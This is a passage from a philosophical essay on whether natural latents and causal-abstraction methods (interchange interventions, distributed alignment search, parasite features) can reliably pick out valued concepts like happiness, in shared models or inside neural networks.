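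Exact redundancy is important here because the weaker condition in Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work allows a latent to include unrelated noise. A reader's comment on *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* illustrates the weaker condition with a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature, and vice versa, but you can't determine the exact temperature from either. An agent could add a private coin toss to a natural latent and still meet this condition, because neither part of the observations carries any information about the toss. If Alice and Bob added different tosses, neither could recover the other's latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that the weaker condition forced an "ugly and confusing caveat" on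 their earlier paper. They have also argued that whenever a latent meets the weaker condition, one that meets the stronger condition also exists, at least approximately. Their first proof contained an invalid step, and they published a new one about a year later.

### One per cent of noise

An exact natural latent requires a rigid connection between the two parts of the observations: some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂. A little noise can break this connection. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in a hundred. All four combinations of 0 and 1 can then occur. A redundant variable has to satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in all four, so it must be constant. But a constant doesn't account for the two bits usually agreeing, so there is no exact natural latent. This is why a commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* calls probabilities of zero "extremely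 load-bearing" in the exact theory.

The documentation of dit, a software package for information theory, describes a similar quantity as a game. Each player sees one of the variables and writes down a symbol without communicating with the others. The players' symbols must always match, but should otherwise vary as much as possible. Two players can share one bit if they have a perfect copy, but with the noisy copy they can guarantee a match only by writing the same symbol every time.

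The amount of information they can share in this way is called the Gács–Körner common information. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) points out that this is also the most information a redundant latent can carry. Aaron Wyner defined another classical quantity, the least information a mediator must carry. An exact natural latent exists only if these two quantities are equal, and for typical distributions they are not. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) concludes that exact natural latents are "measure-zero objects". Its example is two people watching the same room through cameras in opposite corners. The two pictures share roughly what is in the room, but each camera may miss something that the other shows.

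Approximation works well for the noisy bit. If we take X₁ as the latent, mediation is exact and the redundancy error is only 0.08 bits. It works less well for the golden mean process, where the past and the future also share no exact natural latent. The causal state has a redundancy error of 0.67 bits. A constant, which amounts to having no hidden state, is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of 0.25 bits. If we judge each candidate by the larger of its two errors, the constant is the better approximation, even though the observer's forecasts depend on which of the two states the process is in. To choose between the candidates, she needs to know how much each kind of error matters for her purposes.

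### Agents who almost agree

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's developers, shows what can happen when the probabilities differ slightly. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

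For Alice, the million bits are very nearly a natural latent. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, with a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, which is the usual measure of distance and the one de Blanc used, is only about 50 bits. That is the evidence one gets from seeing a supposedly fair coin land heads fifty times in a row. So there can be no general theorem that agents whose distributions are close in this sense have similar natural latents.

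One commenter wasn't sure that this was a fault. A short paper about a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists abandon one theory of the brain for another, and we would expect their concepts to change too. Another commenter suggested that a person in Alice's position would keep two models, one for a working channel and one for a broken channel, and divide her confidence between them. Alice and Bob would then share both sets of concepts and disagree only about which set applied.

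The developers have a partial repair, which builds a different latent by resampling each part of the observations given the rest. In the example, Alice's and Bob's new latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observations. The developers extended this to a general bound, which they call "mediocre" because it grows with the number of variables. In a discussion of the 2025 paper, someone concedes in a reply that the main theorem is still not robust when agents agree only approximately.

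If an agent defines what she values as a natural latent of her own model, a modest amount of evidence could make that latent disappear, as it would if Alice learned that the channel was broken. In Lewis's terms, the agent's word for what she values would then no longer refer to anything, although her earlier model had seemed to give it a definite meaning.

### Differences that do not show

Suppose a patient is sometimes in pain but never shows it in anything the observer records. The observer's causal states can't include this pain, because histories with and without it lead to the same forecasts. It can't be part of a natural latent either. If she added it to one, the result would still be a mediator, but it would not be redundant, because nobody could infer the pain from the observations. Bob's model may have a variable for the pain that Alice's lacks.

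Natural latents also leave out some differences that appear in the records. Let X₁ be what the observer records in the morning and X₂ what she records in the evening. Suppose the patient complains in the morning of headaches that leave no trace in the evening records. The headaches aren't redundant, because X₂ doesn't reveal them, so they aren't part of the natural latent, however bad they are and however plainly he describes them. A causal state would include the headaches if they helped to predict anything later in the record, but not if they came at random and had no later effects.

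This is a problem for using the theorems to define a valued concept, though not a flaw in the theorems themselves, since neither definition was meant to pick out what matters to anyone. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper calls it the remaining challenge. If a human and an AI system agree about future observations, the human could in principle recover a redundant variable she cares about from the AI system's mediator, without making the observations herself. But people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining.

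Better instruments could make the silent pain part of a natural latent, for example if one scanner detected it in the morning, another detected it in the evening, and it usually lasted all day. But the observer would need a reason to look for it, and a definition that mentions only her existing records doesn't provide one.

### Dividing up the observations

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split the observations, and this does a good deal of the work. Take three independent fair bits:

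- a: whether the patient is free of pain
- r: whether it is raining
- s: whether the ward is short of staff

One nurse records a and r, and another records a and s. Both records contain a, and given a they are independent, because rain has nothing to do with staffing. The natural latent is therefore a. Now keep the same three bits with the same probabilities, but let the first nurse record r and a while the second records r and s. The natural latent becomes r:

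| First record | Second record | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| (a, r) | (a, s) | a |
| (r, a) | (r, s) | r |
| (s, a) | (s, r) | s |
| a | (r, s) | a constant |

If the observer had defined "Good" as the natural latent of the two records, it would mean freedom from pain under the first arrangement but rain under the second, even though the patient and the weather are the same in both. The two records together contain all three bits under either arrangement, so someone who saw both records would know just as much.

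The theorem remains true, since it guarantees only that agents who use the *same* split can translate a natural latent. But the split is a non-structural constraint, much like the fixed names of actions in de Blanc's method. An agent that could choose the split freely could make any of the three bits the natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell usually think of X₁ and X₂ as separate in time or space, although their mathematics doesn't require it. This separation makes some splits less arbitrary than others. One can divide a gas at equilibrium into well-separated chunks in many ways, and the temperature is approximately a natural latent for all of them. A concept that holds across many splits depends less on any one choice, but the choice still affects how good the approximation is. With 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, any single roll gives very little information about how the die is loaded, while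 each half of the rolls gives a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating the two halves as the observations.

They also suggest that people can communicate by using words for natural latents, but add that speakers still have to do the hard work of finding out which parts of the world each word concerns. This may not be very hard for "temperature", but it is less clear where to look for "happiness". Two pictures of a person's face, one taken in the morning and one in the evening, may show the same mood, facial habits and nose shape. If each picture reveals all three, the natural latent contains all three. Someone who wants only the mood has to choose different observations or select one part of the latent, and both require some idea of what to look for.

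### Concepts that depend on the person who has them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raises a different doubt in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. The post presents him as expecting an AI system's concepts to be alien to ours. He replies that he wouldn't be surprised if such a system had a recognisable concept of an electron, because any good predictor has to deal with electrons. But he calls human values "heavily reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on facts about the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't in the environment, and a system that never makes an effort might have no use for the concept.

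One reply to a reader who asked for more examples gives "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Someone else objected that people disagree about who counts as married because they weigh religion, law and custom differently. Happiness seems to be reflective. As another reply notes, much of what people want concerns their own emotional states, and most people also want some control over their future.

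If Yudkowsky is right, Alice and Bob could agree about every observation and still lack a common variable for what Alice values, because her concept depends on how her own mind works and Bob's observations may not reveal that. Such a case would not disprove the theorem, because Alice's concept would not meet the theorem's conditions.

One commenter replied that this underestimates what prediction requires. Human behaviour also depends on what goes on inside people, and treating people as having goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. So a system that has to predict people well would probably have fairly explicit variables for what they value, and perhaps even for what they would come to value after further thought. A critic answered that what people say they value differs from what they pursue, and that neither is coherent enough to extend to unfamiliar situations. The first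 commenter replied that a good predictor would need variables for both.

That reply seems plausible for values that affect behaviour, though not for a pain that nobody ever shows. It also widens the relevant observations from the patient's smiles to everything people do and say about happiness. The same commenter sees little reason to expect the system itself to want what these variables represent. He hopes that researchers who could interpret the system's workings might find the variables there.

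## Finding a concept inside a neural network by its causal role

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer until the last layer gives an answer. The activations are unlabeled, so researchers need a way to tell which of them represent a given variable. A researcher who suspects that some of them stand for "this person is happy" can describe the role she expects that variable to play, change those activations, and see whether the network's answers change as the role implies.

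Causal abstraction turns this procedure into a definition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when a brain or neural network carries out a particular algorithm. An algorithm here is a set of variables that runs from inputs to outputs, with each variable depending on earlier ones. An alignment map matches internal states of the network to values of these variables. Intervening on a variable means setting its value and letting everything that depends on it run as usual. The network implements the algorithm if, under some alignment map, interventions on its internal states have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm's variables.

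Many philosophers think an inner state gets its meaning from its causal role. Geiger and colleagues therefore point out that if we allow too many maps, we may attribute too many concepts to the network.

### Swapping a variable

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with two pairs of objects, for example two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two inner variables, S and F. S is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and F is defined the same way for the faces. The answer is "yes" if S = F.

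Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that gets the same answers in a different way. It has two inner values. D1 records whether the shapes match, and D2 is the final answer (1 for "yes"), which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and then outputs. No part of the circuit separately records whether the faces match.

To test whether the circuit implements the algorithm, take two inputs:

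```

S   F   answer     D1  D2
base:    two diamonds, smile and frown    1   0   no         1   0
source:  diamond and square, two smiles   0   1   no         0   0
```

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives one variable the value it has for the source input. If we swap S, then S and F are both 0, so the output changes to "yes". If D1 alone stands for S in the circuit, we make the corresponding swap by copying D1 from the source. The circuit's state becomes (0, 0), and its output is still "no".

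But a different map works. Let D1 stand for S as before, and let F be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. The base state (1, 0) then translates to S = 1 and F = 0. Replacing S with 0 and translating back gives (0, 1), the only circuit state with S = 0 and F = 0, so the circuit now outputs "yes", as the algorithm does.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Suppose the shapes match in half of all inputs. If D1 alone stands for S, swaps of S are accurate 50% of the time. Copying D1 never changes the circuit's answer, but the algorithm's answer changes whenever the two inputs differ in S. With the other map, accuracy is 100%. Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people would still deny that the circuit really uses this algorithm.

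In a trained network, information is usually spread over many neurons. Nobody knows the right map in advance, so researchers use a method called distributed alignment search. They decide how many coordinates each variable gets, then train the map to make swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The map has to be reversible so that they can translate the activations into new coordinates, replace some of these, and translate the result back.

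### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map may serve, a network implements every algorithm for a task that it solves. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers. This is true of sentences and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
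3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that clearly lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps that use values some input could produce, as in distributed alignment search. Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable for real networks. They prove, for example, that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer (the usual design for language models) whose weights are still random.

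The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The activations that inputs actually produce are no more numerous than the whole numbers, and there are far more real numbers than whole numbers. The map can therefore give these activations new coordinates, each of which has a different value for every input. The value of the coordinate for S, for example, is enough to identify the whole input, and therefore to work out S.

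A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. If the combination never occurs when the network runs normally, we can choose which activations the map translates it back to. The combination contains enough information to determine the algorithm's answer after the swap, so we can choose activations that make the network give that answer. There are always enough such activations, because slightly changing activations that clearly lead to an answer doesn't change the answer.

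In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers to every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and stress that the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Their experiments suggest that one often can. They trained a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, to over 99% accuracy on the task with two pairs, using lists of four random numbers as the objects. They then tried to align it with three algorithms, using either linear maps or reversible neural networks, which are more flexible. A linear map makes each new coordinate by multiplying the old ones by fixed numbers and adding the results.

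| Algorithm | Linear maps | Flexible maps |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both pairs, then compare the results | Much less accurate in the third layer than before it | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Compare the left pair, then do the rest in one step | Much less accurate in the third layer than before it | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Copy the first object, then do the rest in one step | About 50% | About 50% |

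The linear maps seem to show where the network stores the variables, but this pattern disappears with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues also tested the network before training, when its weights were random. For the algorithm that compares both pairs, their most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs. Guessing would give about 50%.

The last row of the table seems to contradict the theorem. This may be partly because 50% is easy to reach. If we replace the first object with one from another input, the new object will almost certainly not match the second. The algorithm's answer therefore changes only if the two objects matched before. A map whose swaps never had any effect would be right about half the time.

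To do better, a map needs the exact identity of the first object, and the network nearly loses this information. Among 1,280,000 inputs, Sutter and colleagues found no two with the same activations, but the smallest distance between any two fell from about 0.085 at the input to about 0.0003 in the third layer. A flexible map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but when trained on 1,280,000, it did not get above 55% even on its training examples. They concluded that the map was probably not complex enough to be the one the theorem describes.

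They also tested Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at many stages of training. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. But before training, when their weights were random, flexible maps aligned all four models perfectly with the algorithm. After training, alignment was somewhat worse for the two small models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations may have become so alike that it is hard to extract the names with the map.

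These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A map can succeed where the network fails because it has an effect only when researchers make a swap. Without a swap, translating the activations and then back again changes nothing, so the network still gives wrong answers. With a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the right name, so the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

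### Ketland's theorem for networks

Sutter and colleagues do not present their theorem as a result about Ramsey sentences, but one can read it as a counterpart of Ketland's theorem about when a Ramsey sentence is true. The conditions correspond roughly as follows:

| Ramsey sentence | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Observation terms keep their meaning | Inputs and outputs are fixed |
| The theory has an empirically correct model | The network solves the task |
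| The world has the right number of unobservable things | Different inputs produce different activations |
| Any set counts as a property | Any reversible function counts as an alignment map |

The correspondence is inexact because Ketland's condition on number is strict, while the network only needs enough distinct activations and neurons. The network barely meets this condition for the algorithm that copies the first object. Its activations differ between inputs, but they are so close together that the maps couldn't use the differences.

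Lewis could answer Putnam that a copied relation is not causation. That answer is not available for these network experiments, because the causation is real: researchers change actual activations and the network responds. The result is still trivial, because the map determines which changes to the activations count as changing a variable.

Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in the philosophy of mind in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that if carrying out a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, the requirement is trivial to meet. Chalmers answered that the system must also have separate parts with the right causal relations among them. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it probably applies to such causal accounts too.

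### Linear maps and simple maps

Most researchers in this field allow only linear maps. This restriction meets Newman's demand because it leaves some algorithms unrealised. For instance, no linear map of D1 and D2 makes the circuit give the algorithm's answer after every swap. The restriction also has a justification independent of avoiding triviality, because later parts of a network can easily extract information that an earlier part encodes linearly. Geiger and colleagues report that, in one network trained on the task with two pairs, rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal the algorithm that compares both pairs.

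However, a network might encode some variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. Geiger and colleagues consider features like the days of the week linear but multidimensional. They know of no case where an already trained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such cases in smaller networks. Searching with linear maps alone can't settle the question, because it would miss any non-linear encoding.

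A less strict approach allows any map but prefers simpler ones. This is attractive because, in tests on the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a good alignment required less complex maps as the model learned the task. The model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible eight-layer map aligned the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once training was complete.

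But nobody has a principled rule for trading off accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept off a network's activations, and never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear maps, since these follow the model's own progress most closely, but they cannot justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests they had learned part of the task.

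The restriction to linear maps resembles Lewis's restriction to natural properties. Both work only if what we are looking for is of the favoured kind. For a network, this is partly an empirical question about how training arranges information, which is an advantage over metaphysical naturalness. However, a concept that an agent values could be one that linear maps cannot recover.

### Extending the map to new inputs

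Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, since each map gives researchers control over the network's answers. But they deny that every implementation explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do in situations we haven't observed, and few maps help with that.

In their example, a child has learned the task with shapes and faces. If she really compares the two pairs and then compares the results, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, she never had the general ability we attributed to her. Similarly, a good alignment map should still work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle unusual versions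 of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low, as it would be for a table of answers. But Geiger and colleagues go too far when they say that flexible maps could not even learn the required interventions. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but flexible maps learned the interventions for the other two algorithms very well.

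The 80% accuracy for the untrained network came from inputs that weren't used to train the map, but they were random numbers of the same kind as the training inputs. Success on new inputs of the same kind therefore doesn't show that the network itself uses the algorithm. Researchers have to test inputs that differ in some relevant way, and they need to know what the algorithm should output for them.

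This is easy for names but can be hard for a valued concept. Suppose the observer of the two patients finds a variable in a network that seems to stand for happiness, and wants to test it on people whose lives differ greatly from her patients'. She can check whether it helps predict the network's outputs about them. But to check whether it still stands for *happiness*, she must already be able to judge which of them are happy, and the role definition was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

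### Parasite features

Even linear maps can find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment. A language model writes "the key is" but "the keys are". Suppose that one direction in its activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and that we add a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1). The neuron has no connections to anything later, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

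A map can nevertheless make it look as though the model chooses the verb by gender. It only has to use a coordinate halfway between the direction for gender and the direction for number. Suppose that a positive value in the number direction leads to a plural verb, and that "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both have a value of −0.5. If we swap the mixed coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's, the number value rises by half the difference in gender:

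−0.5 + ½ (1 − (−1)) = 0.5

The model now gives "are" the higher probability. The gender neuron only determined how far the researcher's swap moved the activations in the other direction. It has no influence on anything else in the model, so it did not cause the change the way a feature of the model would.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs into two groups with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions, the directions are not parallel, and the inputs in each group lie close enough together. More exactly, the condition is

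gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d

The smallest distance from the midpoint to either group along the separating direction is d, and *spread* is the largest difference within a group. The other quantities describe values along the steering direction. A value above t fixes the output one way, and a value below −t fixes it the other way. The largest value any input produces is *max*, and *gap* is the smallest distance between t and the magnitude of an input's value.

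To see roughly where the condition comes from, suppose the map multiplies differences along the separating direction by some number k and adds the result to the steering direction. A swap between groups must be able to carry any input past the threshold on the other side, so k × 2d must be more than max + t. A swap within a group must not carry any input across the threshold, so k × spread must be less than the gap. The condition is that some k meets both requirements. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

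They then looked for parasite features in real models. They rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to only two of the coordinates, which is slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a feature that appeared to make verbs singular after men and plural after women. They chose this rule because it is nonsense in English.

The other main case is more worrying because researchers might expect to find the feature. People usually carry a one from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64, but adding 18 and 11 requires no carrying. If a model has a variable for this, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using only rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters. The slightly more flexible maps yielded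 one that controlled the answers well.

But it shows signs of being a parasite. When Sutter and colleagues plotted the two coordinates, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the opposite diagonal controlled whether the answer went up or down by ten. By contrast, for a feature that Pythia really uses, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, inputs lay in the regions that led to their own outputs. The same method could also link carrying to changing the answer by amounts other than ten.

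They also removed the two coordinates from the model altogether:

| What they removed | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two coordinates with the apparent carry variable | 98.8% |
| Two random coordinates, average of ten trials | 99.12% |

The model could still add almost as well. This is strong evidence that it does not depend on the apparent variable, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove.

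"Causally unrelated" is also difficult to define. Sutter and colleagues give two conditions that they believe are usually sufficient. The first is that the directions concern conceptually unrelated features, such as gender and the number of a verb. The second is that moving along the separating direction doesn't affect the threshold for the output. Applying the first condition requires some knowledge of English, so someone who knew only the two directions and the role they jointly play could not use it.

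### Looking for happiness

Suppose the observer has a network that predicts from a patient's notes whether the patient will smile. She proposes an algorithm that first computes whether the patient is happy, then combines this with the rest of the notes to predict a smile. Her colleague proposes a similar algorithm that computes whether the patient is polite instead. If both algorithms predict correctly and the theorem's assumptions hold, the network implements both. When she finds a map for "happy", she learns only that the network makes the right predictions, which she already knew.

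If she allows only linear maps, her discovery could rule out some algorithms, but the variable she finds could still owe its effect to a different one. Suppose a second network recommends changes of treatment based entirely on cost. Its activations may still contain a direction that separates notes about happy patients from notes about unhappy ones, because the notes use different words. A linear map could combine this direction with the one that controls the recommendation. Swapping the value of the resulting variable would change the recommendations as if the network chose treatments to make patients happy. Sutter and colleagues produced something similar in a task that classified texts as positive or negative. Their map changed the model's classification according to whether the text was about food or entertainment, rather than according to the adjectives that expressed approval.

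The causal role of a valued concept usually has two sides: what makes the concept apply and what follows when it does. In these cases, one direction matches the first side and an unrelated direction matches the second, so a search that only checks whether the whole role is filled will find an apparent variable. Removing that variable, or testing the map on unfamiliar inputs, can help show whether the network connects the two sides. Both tests are stricter than checking that swaps have the right effects.

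A variable that passes both tests may still not be the one the observer values. If the network uses a single variable for contentment and for the spasm of tetanus, that variable could pass, and she would still have to decide whether it is what she wants for her patients. She would also need such tests with a natural latent, because even if the network's model contains a variable equivalent to one of hers, she still has to find the activations that carry it.
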